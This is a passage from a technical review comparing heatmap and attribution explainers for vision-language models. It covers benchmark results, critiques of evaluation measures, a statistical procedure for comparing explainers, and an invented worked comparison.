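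Some of the variation in the rankings is noise. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation had identical insertion, deletion and localisation scores for CLIP on ImageNet, probably because guided backpropagation changes only a type of unit that CLIP lacks. Yet their average ranks were 5.83 and 7.50. The ImageNet ranks also differ between the main paper and its supplement. SmoothGrad is best for CLIP in the main table, with an average rank of 2.83, but in the supplement its average rank is 5.50 and a variant of integrated gradients is best with 3.33.

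The six measures are not independent. The two localisation measures have the same value in every ImageNet row, so one result counts twice. Both measures restore parts of a blurred image and record the model's output, which makes them closer to insertion tests than to comparisons with marked objects.

Kowsar and colleagues attribute the differences between ViT-Base and CLIP to training, reasoning that both have the same architecture with 32-pixel patches. But the ViT-Base model they list for ImageNet has 16-pixel patches, so patch size could also matter.

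Even for CLIP alone, the results depend on the set-up. Grad-CAM came second in the tests by Kowsar and colleagues but was among the weakest explainers in those by Zhao and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues used a different version of CLIP and explained the similarity it computed between an image and a text, whereas Kowsar and colleagues removed the text encoder.

### Medical models and altered heatmaps

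Imran, Lee and Lee (2026) compared MATEX, their explainer for medical image-text models, with M2IB, RISE, plain gradients and the 2021 method on chest X-rays paired with report phrases. In their main tables, they judge the maps by faithfulness, using changes in the model's confidence and a retraining test similar to ROAR. They also list overlap with expert-marked findings as a measure. On the retraining test for images, MATEX scored 37.9%, slightly below M2IB at 38.7% and well above the 2021 method at 24.4%.

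MATEX also brightens the part of the image named in the report phrase, whether or not the model used it. That can improve overlap with expert markings without making the map more faithful. It may also highlight the wrong lung, because the paper places "right apex" in the right half of the image, while chest X-rays conventionally show the patient's right side on the left. Unlike Xiong and colleagues in their study of generative models, Imran and colleagues do not describe first checking that the model's output depended on the marked region.

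Zhao and colleagues give only a few examples for chest X-rays. In these, Grad-ECLIP highlighted a whole lobe when applied to the original CLIP and the abnormality itself when applied to a version fine-tuned on chest X-rays. The contrast is plausible, but so few examples cannot show how often it occurs.

*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) found that CLIP heatmaps can be altered while the model's prediction stays the same. A convincing heatmap and a correct prediction are therefore not enough to show what the model relied on, especially if someone with an interest in the outcome supplied the image. An auditor would need to know where the image came from and test whether changing the highlighted region changes the score.

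## Models that generate answers, captions and reasoning

CLIP produces one similarity score for an image and a caption, whereas a model that generates text produces a probability for every token it writes. The user therefore has to choose which probability, or combination of probabilities, to explain. That choice can change which image patch ranks as most important, even if the model and the explanation method stay the same.

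### One word, a sentence or a contrast

Suppose a model captions a photograph "red double-decker bus". The table gives invented probabilities for the three words, treating each as one token. One patch of the photograph shows the bus's painted side and another shows its upper windows. The earlier words of the caption stay in place throughout.

| Word | Intact image | Painted side removed | Upper windows removed |
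|---|---|---|---|
| "red" | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| "double-decker" | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| "bus" | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

In the map for "red", the painted side ranks first, because removing it lowers that word's probability by 0.55, compared with 0.05 for the windows. One way to score the whole caption is to add up the three probabilities. Removing the painted side lowers this sum by 0.61 and removing the windows lowers it by 0.67, so the windows rank first. If we add up the log-probabilities instead, the drops are 2.57 for the painted side and 2.05 for the windows. The painted side now ranks first, because logarithms give extra weight to a word whose probability falls close to zero.

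A user may instead want to know why the model wrote "red" and not "blue". The target score is then $\log p(\text{red}) - \log p(\text{blue})$. A patch that shows a painted vehicle but not its colour may raise the probability of both words by the same factor. The patch would then score zero for this contrast, although it could score highly for "red" alone.

Neither patch has much effect on "bus", because "double-decker" already makes "bus" likely. But the model wrote "double-decker" because of the windows, so the image influenced "bus" indirectly. An explanation that keeps the earlier words fixed misses this indirect influence. Letting the model write a new caption after each removal would include it, but the new caption might not contain "bus", and there would no longer be a single probability to compare. Removal tests on generated text therefore usually keep the original words.

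Chen, Tan and Shen (2026), in *Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs*, treat the influence of earlier words as a source of error. In their example, a map for a duck's neck highlights its wing. They prove that a word's map can change with the preceding text even when the image and the word stay the same. This change is not in itself a fault, because a faithful map should reflect the earlier words if they affected how the model arrived at "neck".

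Their alternative places the word in the prompt and measures the last layer's attention from that word to the image. It then subtracts the average attention to the image from the two special tokens next to the word. The result shows which parts of the image the model links to the word, but it doesn't explain why the model generated the word.

In Qwen2-VL-7B, 9.7% of the prompt-based map's total score fell on the marked part of an object, compared with 8.3% for TAM and 2.5% for rollout. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the prompt-based map again had a larger share on the part than TAM (7.6% compared with 5.3%), but TAM had better overlap (an IoU of 10.5% compared with 7.9%). These tests provide little evidence about faithfulness in ordinary generation, because the prompt for the competing explainers included an instruction to return only the target word. A model can copy a word from its instructions without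 using the image, so a faithful map for that word might not highlight the object.

### Explainers built for generated text

LLaVA-CAM adapts a smoothed variant of Grad-CAM to the probabilities of generated tokens, so it needs activations and gradients. In *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) criticise it for depending heavily on the chosen layer and argue that gradient methods of this kind mix the influence of the image with that of the text.

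TAM uses activations without gradients. According to *AnswerMap*, it projects the vectors of the image tokens onto a generated word through the model's output layer. With $h_p$ as the vector of image token $p$ and $u_w$ as the output layer's vector for word $w$, the starting score is

$$M_p(w) = u_w \cdot h_p$$

When image tokens come before the question, they cannot attend to it, so the starting map for "red" is the same for every question about the photograph. Token Activation Map (TAM) then estimates how much of the activation comes from the surrounding text and reduces that part. *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (2025) reports that in an ordinary activation map, the word "with" and the full stop had stronger image activations than the words for objects. TAM largely removed these activations.

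Weak activations for "with" match what people expect, but they may not be more faithful. Shen argues that function words can be decisive when a model generates text and often have clear, meaningful maps. TAM's evaluation includes how much its maps overlap with marked objects, which also measures plausibility. TAM explains one token at a time, so it has no map for a whole sentence.

Shen's GLIMPSE extends the 2021 method of Chefer and colleagues to whole responses. It gives more weight to heads whose attention falls where the gradients are positive, and to layers that are deep or have large gradients. After one backward pass per generated token, it merges the image maps $R_t$ of the individual tokens into one:

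$$M = \sum_t \beta_t R_t, \qquad \beta_t = \frac{p_t\,a_t}{\sum_k p_k\,a_k}$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of generated token $t$, and $a_t$ is the prompt's average relevance to that token. Evidence that reached a token through earlier generated words can count towards $R_t$, but the final map includes scores only for the image and the prompt.

The weighting suits a user who wants to know what supports an answer overall, but it can hide the source of an error. In one example, the model listed noodles among dishes that contained none. It had low confidence in the word, so "noodles" contributed little to the merged map. To find the source of the error, a developer has to look at the separate map for that word.

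Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Where do large vision-language models look at when answering questions?*, optimise a mask for the whole answer. Their method combines gradients with removal. It builds on iGOS++, which uses integrated gradients to adjust a mask so that hiding the selected region weakens the answer and keeping only that region preserves it. The method also selects the generated tokens that depend on the image by comparing each token's probability with and without the image. Chen, Guo and colleagues object that a token's probability may rise and then fall as the image is restored, so comparing only the two endpoints can miss the token's dependence on the image.

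EAGLE, the explainer that Chen and colleagues propose, uses only removal. It divides the image into a set $V$ of irregular regions and scores a subset $S$ by how well it supports the chosen words alone and how much the words suffer without it:

$$F(S) = \sum_t p(y_t \mid S, q, y_{<t}) + \sum_t \big[1 - p(y_t \mid V\setminus S, q, y_{<t})\big]$$

where $q$ is the prompt and $y_{<t}$ is the text generated before token $t$. A greedy search then ranks the regions by this score. A word whose probability never changes adds the same amount for every subset, so it does not affect the ranking. Gradient methods lack this property if they combine words after rescaling each word's map.

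EAGLE also estimates how much each word depends on the image. If $p_t(r)$ is the word's probability with the top $r$ regions visible, the estimate is

$$I_t = \sum_r \Big(p_t(r) - \min_j p_t(j)\Big)$$

A low value means that the word's probability barely changed as the image appeared. Chen and colleagues attribute such words to language priors, the model's expectations about which words usually follow which. For "bus" in the example, this would be only partly right, because the preceding word that made "bus" likely came from the image.

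*AnswerMap* asks the model about parts of the image. It cuts the image into eight rows and eight columns, shows each strip alone, and asks whether the strip contains what the question is about. The score of a cell is the product of the "yes" probabilities for its row and column:

$$M_{ij} = p_i^{\text{row}}\,p_j^{\text{col}}$$

This takes 16 runs of the model, compared with 65 for occlusion on the same grid. If two matching objects are in opposite corners, the map also highlights the two empty corners, because each shares a row with one object and a column with the other.

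The method needs output probabilities but no attention weights or gradients, so it worked on OpenAI's closed model GPT-6-sol through its commercial interface. The map shows where the model identifies relevant content when asked about each strip. The method does not use the model's original answer, so a separate test is needed to show whether that content affected the answer.

### Yes-or-no questions

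On POPE's questions about objects, Gu and colleagues found that LLaVA-CAM ranked image regions about as well as chance and that iGOS++ did only slightly better. They also tested the explainers on RePOPE errors, where the aim was to find the regions that recover the correct answer. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-CAM scored 0.370 for insertion and 0.363 for deletion, while iGOS++ scored 0.359 and 0.378. LLaVA-CAM was therefore slightly ahead on these errors, but both methods were still near chance. Greedy search scored 0.768 and 0.160.

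*AnswerMap* examined 4,006 "yes" answers on POPE, of which 223 were wrong because the object was not in the image. Deleting the map's region changed 41.0% of the correct answers, while deleting a random region changed 1.4%. In Lan and colleagues' tests, blacking out an object's whole bounding box usually left the answer unchanged. The results may differ because the models and questions did, but the map's region may also have included useful context around the object.

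Deleting the region identified by the map changed 69.5% of the hallucinated "yes" answers, while deleting a random region changed 11.2%. This suggests that many of these answers depended on particular regions, as they would if the model mistook one object for another or inferred it from the scene. *AnswerMap* instead describes such answers as anchored nowhere in the image, because the highest score on the map was usually lower for them.

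### Text in images and questions about objects

The removal test in which raw attention did no better than chance on GQA also covered TAM and the 2021 method. The next table shows how often deleting the top-ranked cells changed a correct answer from Qwen3-VL-4B, for questions about text in images (TextVQA) and about objects (GQA). The last column comes from a separate task in which the model points to a described object. It shows the probability that the map gives the place where the model points a higher score than a random cell, with 0.5 as chance.

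| Explainer | TextVQA | GQA | GQA without yes/no questions | Agreement with the model's pointing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 53.4% | 22.4% | 26.2% | 0.824 |
| Occlusion | 48.8% | 18.2% | 19.2% | 0.649 |
| 2021 method | 36.8% | 17.1% | 15.3% | 0.656 |
| TAM | 33.2% | 8.8% | 13.9% | 0.693 |
| Raw attention, best layer | 18.8% | 3.0% | 2.2% | 0.380 |
| Random cells | 8.2% | 4.5% | 5.6% | 0.486 |

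Gradients helped here, since the 2021 method changed far more answers than raw attention did. TAM came close to the 2021 method on TextVQA and on GQA questions without yes-or-no answers, but fell well behind when yes-or-no questions were included. This is probably because TAM relies on patches that activate the answer word. A patch showing a printed number may activate that number, but no patch looks like "yes". TAM also beat the 2021 method at matching the model's pointing, so which method does better depends on the test as well as the question.

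The pointing column should be treated as weaker evidence than the deletion results. AnswerMap's map and the model's pointing are both responses to questions about where something is, so they can agree even if neither shows what the model used to answer a different question.

AnswerMap's advantage over occlusion also shrinks in other models. On TextVQA, deletion changed 51.1% of answers with AnswerMap and 50.3% with occlusion in Qwen3-VL-8B, 45.8% and 45.0% in the 30-billion-parameter version, and 50.4% and 50.0% in InternVL3.5-8B. In those models, AnswerMap's main benefit is that it needs a quarter as many runs as occlusion.

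### Captions and short answers

Chen and colleagues tested EAGLE on COCO captions and on MMVP, a set of questions about visual details. They used LLaVA-1.5-7B, two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5-4B. The target score was the average probability of the selected tokens, either for the whole response or for a subset that Chen and colleagues call sensitive tokens. Averaged over the four models, the insertion area minus the deletion area was:

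| Explainer | Captions, whole text | Captions, sensitive tokens | MMVP, whole text | MMVP, sensitive tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CAM | −0.015 | −0.021 | −0.003 | −0.006 |
| Adapted iGOS++ | 0.041 | 0.064 | 0.011 | 0.034 |
| EAGLE | 0.224 | 0.326 | 0.081 | 0.203 |

The explainers rank in the same order in all four columns, but the gaps between them depend strongly on which words are scored. On MMVP, EAGLE's score is two and a half times as high for the sensitive tokens as for the whole text. Many words in a short answer repeat the question or follow from grammar, so they remain likely however the image is changed. Averaging over them makes all the explainers look more alike.

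This also affects the headline gains in insertion that Chen and colleagues report, which average 20.0% for captions and 20.6% for question answering. The caption figure matches the whole-text scores. On MMVP, however, the whole-text gain over the better competitor averages only about 5%, and the reported 20.6% is much closer to the gain for sensitive tokens.

EAGLE leads partly because its search optimises the probabilities that the insertion and deletion metrics measure. It is also much slower than LLaVA-CAM, taking 258 seconds rather than 15 to explain a caption from LLaVA-1.5-7B, but it used less graphics memory (16 GB compared with 37 GB).

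Chen and colleagues also report that EAGLE beat TAM on the pointing game for object words, by 36% when boxes marked the objects and by 43% when exact outlines did. That comparison is less circular, but it measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### Open questions

Shen tested GLIMPSE with Qwen2.5-VL-32B on open-ended questions from VQA-HAT, a dataset with heatmaps of human attention. In the removal tests, Shen deleted up to 30% of the image patches or restored up to 30% of them to a blurred image. Shen rescaled the log-likelihood of the response so that the blurred image scored 0 and the intact image scored 1.

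| Map | Rank correlation with human attention | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.015 | 0.723 | 0.249 |
| Rollout | −0.010 | 0.901 | 0.133 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.020 | 0.782 | 0.251 |
| 2021 method, all layers | −0.153 | 0.896 | 0.194 |
| 2021 method, last 12 layers | 0.171 | 0.719 | 0.321 |
| GLIMPSE | 0.250 | 0.617 | 0.424 |
| Human attention | | 0.589 | 0.502 |

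In this test, the 2021 method did worse than raw attention when it used all layers, the opposite of the result on Qwen3-VL-4B. When restricted to the last 12 layers, it beat raw attention on insertion and roughly matched it on deletion. Shen attributes the failure to noise that builds up over many layers. This is plausible, since the 32-billion-parameter model has about 64 layers and Qwen3-VL-4B has 36, but the questions and the tests also differ. Results for the 2021 method are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which layers it used.

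GLIMPSE's lead also depends on the extra weight it gives to deep layers. Without that weight, its maps scored below chance at the places where people looked most. Shen reports the settings that gave the best results and does not describe choosing them on a separate set of questions, so the scores may be somewhat too high.

The human heatmaps scored better than every explainer on both removal tests, although they contain no information about the model. Apparently, people and the model needed many of the same regions, and the explainers missed some of them. Human attention is still an unreliable standard for judging the explanation of a single answer. For the question "What type of court is this?", people looked at the player, while GLIMPSE highlighted the orange clay and the lines. The model correctly answered that it was a clay court and mentioned both features, so GLIMPSE's map was at least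 as reasonable as the human one.

Xing and colleagues had found a rank correlation of −0.20 with human attention on the same dataset and concluded that vision-language models look at different regions from people. Shen argues that the optimised masks caused the difference, because they favour small scattered areas over complete regions. The two results came from different models and possibly different questions, so they cannot resolve the disagreement. They show, however, that a claim about where a model looks can depend as much on the explanation method as on the model.

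### Evidence that passes through written reasoning

Indirect influence matters more when a model reasons in writing before it answers. The model may read a number from a chart in its first sentence and use it in a calculation several sentences later. The final answer may then depend mostly on the written number, and a map of the answer's direct links to the image could be almost empty.

VTRACE, the method of Yuan and colleagues, adds up the direct and indirect routes. For each pair of tokens, it first measures how much the earlier token contributed to the attention update of the later one. The measure uses attention weights and value vectors but no gradients. It subtracts the average contribution of the token's modality and counts only contributions that point in the same direction as the update. After rescaling these scores into a matrix $\hat W$, VTRACE computes

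$$R = \gamma\hat W + \gamma^2\hat W^2 + \gamma^3\hat W^3 + \cdots = (I-\gamma\hat W)^{-1} - I$$

The first term contains direct links, the second contains routes through one intermediate token, and so on. The sum has finitely many terms because each token can influence only later ones. $\gamma$ controls the weight given to longer routes.

Suppose patch P has a direct link of 0.1 to the answer and links of 0.4 to each of two reasoning words, which each have a link of 1 to the answer. Patch Q has only a direct link of 0.4. Q ranks first if only direct links count. With $\gamma = 0.5$, P scores $0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.25 \times (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.25$ and Q scores 0.20, so P ranks first. With $\gamma = 0.2$, P scores 0.052 and Q scores 0.080, so Q ranks first. The ranking therefore depends on $\gamma$, which is an assumption about how much evidence is kept at each step.

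In an example from Yuan and colleagues, an officer's cap was important evidence. It ranked 164th of 176 patches by direct links alone, 51st by the strongest single route, and second by all routes together.

They compared VTRACE with seven explainers on six sets of visual reasoning problems, using Qwen3-VL-8B. FlashTrace, one of the seven, follows influence through generated words for a limited number of steps. With only image tokens removed, insertion minus deletion was:

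| Benchmark | Rollout | AttnLRP | FlashTrace | VTRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar | 0.100 | 0.179 | 0.161 | 0.248 |
| MathVista | 0.190 | 0.241 | 0.246 | 0.351 |
| MMMU | 0.183 | 0.193 | 0.201 | 0.286 |
| MMMU-Pro | 0.160 | 0.180 | 0.154 | 0.267 |
| MathVerse | 0.240 | 0.250 | 0.303 | 0.388 |
| VisualPuzzles | 0.145 | 0.207 | 0.152 | 0.248 |

VTRACE scored highest on every benchmark. AttnLRP and FlashTrace each beat the other on three. As in the joint ranking of image and text, much of VTRACE's lead comes from following the indirect routes. Leaving them out reduced its average score from 0.304 to 0.216, close to the averages of AttnLRP and FlashTrace.

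Rollout did much better here than on TextVQA or Shen's open questions. One possible reason is that the target score covers the entire reasoning text, which may mention many parts of the image, so even a diffuse map highlights something relevant. AttnLRP still beat rollout on all six benchmarks by this measure, although rollout was ahead on insertion alone for MMMU, MMMU-Pro and MathVerse.

The test keeps the original reasoning fixed and measures how its likelihood changes as patches are removed. It therefore credits a patch for supporting any sentence, including one that did not affect the final answer. The results show which patches supported the response as a whole, but they are weaker evidence of which patches supported the final answer.

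VTRACE also beat the best competing scores on both correct and wrong responses when Yuan and colleagues analyzed them separately, though its lead was smaller on the wrong ones. It used less memory than AttnLRP, at 31 GB compared with 87 GB for about 3,000 tokens.

### When the text contradicts the highlighted region

A model's written reasoning can itself look like an explanation. *SPD-Faith Bench* tests such reasoning with 3,000 pairs of photographs that differ in known ways, such as an object's colour, position or presence. The model has to describe the differences, which is hard to do from general knowledge.

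When attention covers the edited region but the text gives the wrong attribute, the benchmark classifies the error as a dissociation between perception and reasoning, and describes the text as a rationalisation that overrides the visual evidence. The attention map alone doesn't show whether this happened or the model simply misread the image, but a researcher could use the paired photographs to undo the edit and see whether the description changes.

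GLM-4.5V detected that there was a difference in 92.5% of the pairs with several differences, but its score for faithful reasoning was only 58.3%. That score measures whether the written reasoning matches the evidence in the images, not whether it reflects the process that produced the answer. A model that misread an image and correctly described its misreading would therefore lose points.

The benchmark also tested whether models contradicted themselves when asked separately if two images were the same and if they were different. GPT-4o did so on 5.0% of the easy pairs and 22.8% of the hard ones, which *SPD-Faith Bench* interprets as a sign that uncertainty makes reasoning less faithful. But seven of the nine open models contradicted themselves less often on hard pairs than on easy ones. A model that misses the difference both times will consistently answer "same", so fewer contradictions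 don't necessarily mean more faithful reasoning.

Attention to the image in Qwen2.5-VL fell steadily as the model reasoned, and *SPD-Faith Bench* attributes answers that ignore the image to this decline. That may explain some errors, but attention would also fall if the model had already written down the visual information it needed, as the indirect routes in VTRACE suggest. A low attention weight late in the reasoning therefore doesn't show whether the model has lost the evidence or already put it into the text.

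### Video and audio

The main tests of EAGLE, GLIMPSE, AnswerMap and VTRACE use still images, so their rankings may not carry over to video or audio. Shen names video as a next step, and Yuan and colleagues list handling several images and longer inputs as open problems for VTRACE. AnswerMap took its row-and-column design from GridProbe (2026), the closest work on video. GridProbe arranges a video's frames in a grid and asks the model about each row and column. It uses the scores to choose which frames the model should see, not to explain an answer.

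Removal tests would also be harder to interpret on video. Neighbouring frames often show the same object, so deleting the frame the model used may leave its answer unchanged.

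## How to run a comparison that can be trusted

Few studies of multimodal explanations include a test that their maps could fail. Kibria and colleagues counted 81 uses of an evaluation method across 52 studies. In 47 of these, researchers judged the explanations informally, for example by comparing them with intuition or expert knowledge. They used an objective measure in 26 and a structured user study in three, and the other five fit none of these categories. No study scrambled the model's weights to see whether the maps would change, and no objective measure captured the interaction between modalities.

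The 26 objective evaluations are also weaker than they sound. The review counts 18 of them as tests of faithfulness, but nine of those studies used scores such as BLEU, which counts the phrases that a generated text shares with a human-written one. A text can therefore score well without reflecting what the model used. The review describes only two studies that removed features in order of importance: the 2021 study by Chefer and colleagues and one that modifies its method.

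### Measures that disagree

Using objective measures doesn't settle the matter, because they often rank explainers differently. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *M4*, applied five measures to several explainers, testing images and text separately:

- the average drop in the target score when the highest-ranked features go first
- the area between the curves for deleting the highest-ranked and the lowest-ranked features first
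- infidelity, which masks random parts of the input and measures how badly the map predicts the change in output (lower is better)
- a consensus score, which measures how similar a map is to the average map over several models
- a synthetic test, in which painted patches reverse an image's label during training, so a correct map should highlight the patches

The correlations between these measures ranged from −0.59 to 0.58. The −0.59, between infidelity and the consensus score, is a sign of agreement, because lower infidelity is better. The correlations near zero are more worrying. The drop on deletion correlated at −0.01 with the consensus score and −0.06 with infidelity. Even the two measures based on deletion correlated at only 0.29.

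The results for one image classifier, ResNet-50, show how much the choice matters:

| Map | Drop on deletion (higher is better) | Area between curves (higher is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) | Synthetic patches (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.599 | 0.008 | 3.015 | 0.078 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.628 | 0.424 | 2.496 | 1.000 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.709 | 0.377 | 2.373 | 0.999 |
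| SmoothGrad | 0.701 | 0.369 | 2.323 | 0.998 |

Grad-CAM is the worst of the three explainers on the first measure and the best on the second. Its score of 0.628 on the first is only slightly above the 0.599 that a random map gets. With the synthetic patches, all three explainers can be distinguished from the random map but not from each other.

The consensus score has a basic flaw as a measure of faithfulness, because a map can score 1 without using any of the models. For example, a fixed map with a bright spot in the centre would be the same for every model, so it would match the average perfectly.

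Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, used 20 measures to compare 17 explainers on images, 3D volumes and point clouds, but not text. They tested whether each explainer's ranks under different measures varied less than random ranks would. On images, the ranks did so in a large majority of cases for expected gradients and two other explainers, but in only about 27% of cases for occlusion, input times gradient and two others. The test used at most 11 ranks, so it could have missed moderate agreement. Even so, a study that uses one or two measures could easily get a different winner with other measures.

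Averaging the scores doesn't solve this, because the measures have different units and a few extreme values can dominate the average. Klein and colleagues instead rank the explainers on each measure and report each explainer's average rank and its spread. Ranking removes the problem of units but hides the size of the gaps, since leads of 0.001 and 0.3 both move an explainer up one place.

Klein and colleagues also found a bias that affects comparisons of attention and gradients. Three measures of a map's complexity treat every pixel separately, so they favour maps made of a few isolated pixels. Attention and Grad-CAM maps ranked as significantly more complex on these measures, although the researchers thought the maps looked more localised and less noisy.

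Explainers also disagree with each other. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2024) compared six common explainers on tables, text and images. They measured, among other things, what share of top-ranked features two explainers had in common and whether those features had the same sign. Disagreement was frequent, though it doesn't by itself show which explainer is right. The practitioners they studied mostly resolved it with ad hoc rules.

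### What the impossibility theorem rules out

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a limit on explainers that are both complete and linear. An explainer is complete if its scores add up to the change in the target score, and linear if its map for a weighted sum of two models is the same weighted sum of their maps. Integrated gradients and Shapley values have both properties.

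The theorem concerns a person who sees only the scores and has to decide whether a claim about the model's behaviour near the input is true, such as the claim that slightly increasing a feature would raise the target score. If the model could be any member of a moderately rich class, a condition neural networks easily meet, the person can't beat a coin toss in the worst case. Their lowest rate of correct decisions over all models for which the claim is true, plus their lowest rate over all models for which it is false, is at most 1, and a coin toss achieves 1.

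Integrated gradients can give a feature the same score in two models that respond differently to a small change in it. Suppose each model has one feature, with a reference value of 0 and an actual value of 1. As the feature increases from 0 to 1, the first model's output rises steadily from 0 to 0.5. The second model's output rises from 0 to 1 by the halfway point, then falls to 0.5. The feature's score is 0.5 in both models. But if these trends continue past 1, a small further increase in the feature would raise the first model's output and lower the second's.

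So the theorem rules out a guarantee, but integrated gradients may still do better than guessing on the models people train, which may behave more regularly than the worst case. The theorem also doesn't cover raw attention, rollout or the 2021 method, because their scores are not complete, though these methods have no guarantee either. Nor does it apply to removal tests, which run the model again instead of inferring its behaviour from the map. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task concretely first, because repeated runs of the model can then do better than a more complex explainer.

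### The procedure

1. State the question that the maps have to answer. "Which patches could the model not do without?" and "Which patches would have been enough?" can have different answers, and an explainer may do well on only one of them. If the question concerns a single suspicious region, removing it and rerunning the model is simpler than using an explainer.

2. Fix the target score, the layers, the treatment of signs and the resolution before looking at any results. Each of these can change the ranking, so leaving them open lets a researcher pick the settings that favour one side. If the question is what supported the answer, rank features by their signed scores, because ranking by absolute size can put counter-evidence at the top. Average all maps onto the same grid of patches. Choose the remaining settings on separate questions.

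3. Include random, uniform and centre-weighted maps as controls. The random map shows how much of a score comes from the test itself. The centre-weighted map shows how much comes from photographers putting objects in the middle. A uniform map gives every patch the same score, so it should do no better than random. If it does, the software may be breaking ties in a way that favours some part of the image.

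4. Use several replacements for the removed features and report each result, because a change of replacement alone can reverse a ranking.

5. Test the image alone, the words alone and both together. An explainer can rank patches well and words badly, and tests of one modality miss the part of the score that needs both.

6. Sort the questions by redundancy, using four runs of the model (with both inputs, only the image, only the text and neither), because the image test can't separate explainers on questions where the image hardly matters. These runs involve no explainer, so the sorting can't favour one.

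7. Add a test with a known answer, such as paired models that reason in different ways or painted patches like those in *M4*. Removal tests share an assumption about altered inputs, and a known answer provides a check that doesn't depend on it. First confirm that the model really relies on the intended evidence.

8. Report the difference between explainers with an interval, separately for each task. An average over tasks depends on how many questions of each kind the researcher happened to include.

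The benchmark by Ky and colleagues shows why the second step needs care, even in a study that documents its settings well. One passage describes the target score as the probability of the tokens that the model generated, while another refers to the ground-truth tokens, and these probabilities differ whenever the model is wrong. Integrated gradients started from a black image, but the removal test replaced patches with blurred ones, so the explainer and the test represented missing information differently. Ky and colleagues also limited Qwen2.5-VL to 313,600 pixels (560 by 560 for a square image) to keep the explainers within memory. The maps therefore explain the model at a restricted resolution, which could matter for questions about small print.

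Coding errors are another risk, because Ky and colleagues had to rewrite or heavily adapt every explainer except TAM. *XAI-Units* (2025) proposes benchmarking explainers with unit tests, which are small checks that code does what it should. The toy models $\min(1, u+v)$ and $uv$ can serve the same purpose. A correct implementation of integrated gradients, starting from (0, 0), returns about 0.5 for each input in both models.

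Kibria and colleagues call for a standard reporting guideline for explainability, modelled on those for clinical trials of AI systems. The settings in the second step would be a sensible core for such a guideline.

### How many questions

Both explainers should score the same questions, so that the researcher can analyse the difference on each one. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of these differences and $\delta$ the smallest average gap worth detecting. For an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the 5% significance level, the number of questions is about

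$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With $\sigma = 0.10$, detecting a gap of 0.02 takes about 196 questions. Detecting a gap of 0.001, the size of AttnLRP's lead over rollout in the benchmark by Ky and colleagues, takes about 78,400.

The value of 0.10 is only illustrative, and a researcher should estimate it from a pilot study. It is not the standard deviation of the scores themselves, which benchmarks usually report. If two explainers each have a standard deviation of 0.13 and their scores have a correlation of 0.7, the differences have a standard deviation of

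$$\sqrt{0.13^2 + 0.13^2 - 2 \times 0.7 \times 0.13^2} \approx 0.10$$

With a correlation of 0.3 it would be 0.15, and the required number of questions would more than double.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. If six questions share each photograph and their differences have a correlation of 0.2, the researcher needs $1 + 5 \times 0.2 = 2$ times as many questions, or about 392 for a gap of 0.02. Comparing more explainers also raises the number. Nine explainers form 36 pairs, and if the researcher divides the 5% significance level by 36 to limit false positives, the comparison needs about 410 independent questions.

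Adding more questions can't make up for testing too few models. A study that tests one model on 78,400 questions can measure a tiny gap precisely in that model, but it can't show whether the gap exists in other models.

### An invented comparison

Suppose a developer wants to know whether rollout or integrated gradients is better at finding the patches and words that support an open 7-billion-parameter model's answers. The numbers that follow are invented.

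The developer picks 600 photographs with one question each, half about whether an object is present and half about printed text. The target score is the probability of the answer that the model generated. Rollout uses all layers and the row of the last prompt token. Integrated gradients uses 50 steps from a blurred image and padding tokens, and ranks features by their signed scores. Both methods produce maps on a 24-by-24 grid of patches. The developer writes down all these choices before running the tests.

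Removing the whole image lowers the target score by at least 0.2 for 200 of the object questions and 280 of the text questions. The developer set the 0.2 threshold in advance and reports the other 120 questions separately. The main measure is the area between the two deletion curves, averaged over three replacements.

| Image test | Objects (200 questions) | Printed text (280 questions) |
|---|---|---|
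| Rollout | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Random map | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Uniform map, ties broken at random | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Centre-weighted map | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Rollout minus integrated gradients | 0.030 | −0.050 |
| 95% interval for the difference | 0.016 to 0.044 | −0.062 to −0.038 |
| Difference with grey patches | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Difference with blurred patches | 0.04 | −0.06 |
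| Difference with patches left out | 0.00 | −0.04 |

Integrated gradients is clearly better on printed text, whichever replacement the developer uses. On objects, rollout leads and the interval for the difference excludes zero, but the lead disappears when the developer leaves patches out instead of covering them. Integrated gradients also scores slightly below the centre-weighted map on object questions, so its maps may be of little use for them.

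Pooling the 480 questions would give integrated gradients a lead of 0.017. With 400 object questions and 100 text questions, the same results on each type would give rollout a lead of 0.014. Because the lead depends on the mix of questions, neither figure shows which explainer is better.

In the word test, integrated gradients leads rollout by 0.07 (interval 0.062 to 0.078) on the 560 questions where the answer depended on the words. For the combined test, the developer uses the synergistic faithfulness score and keeps the 400 questions where image and text clearly interact. Rollout leads by 0.005, but the interval of −0.005 to 0.015 includes zero, so the test doesn't show which method is better.

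For the test with a known answer, the developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on images in which a small painted marker determines the answer. Removing the marker changes the copy's answer in 99% of 200 new images. The highest-scoring patch lies on the marker in 88% of integrated-gradients maps and 41% of rollout maps. The marker covers four of the 576 patches, so a patch chosen at random would lie on it less than 1% of the time. Rollout therefore finds the evidence in some images but often misses it, even when it is obvious.

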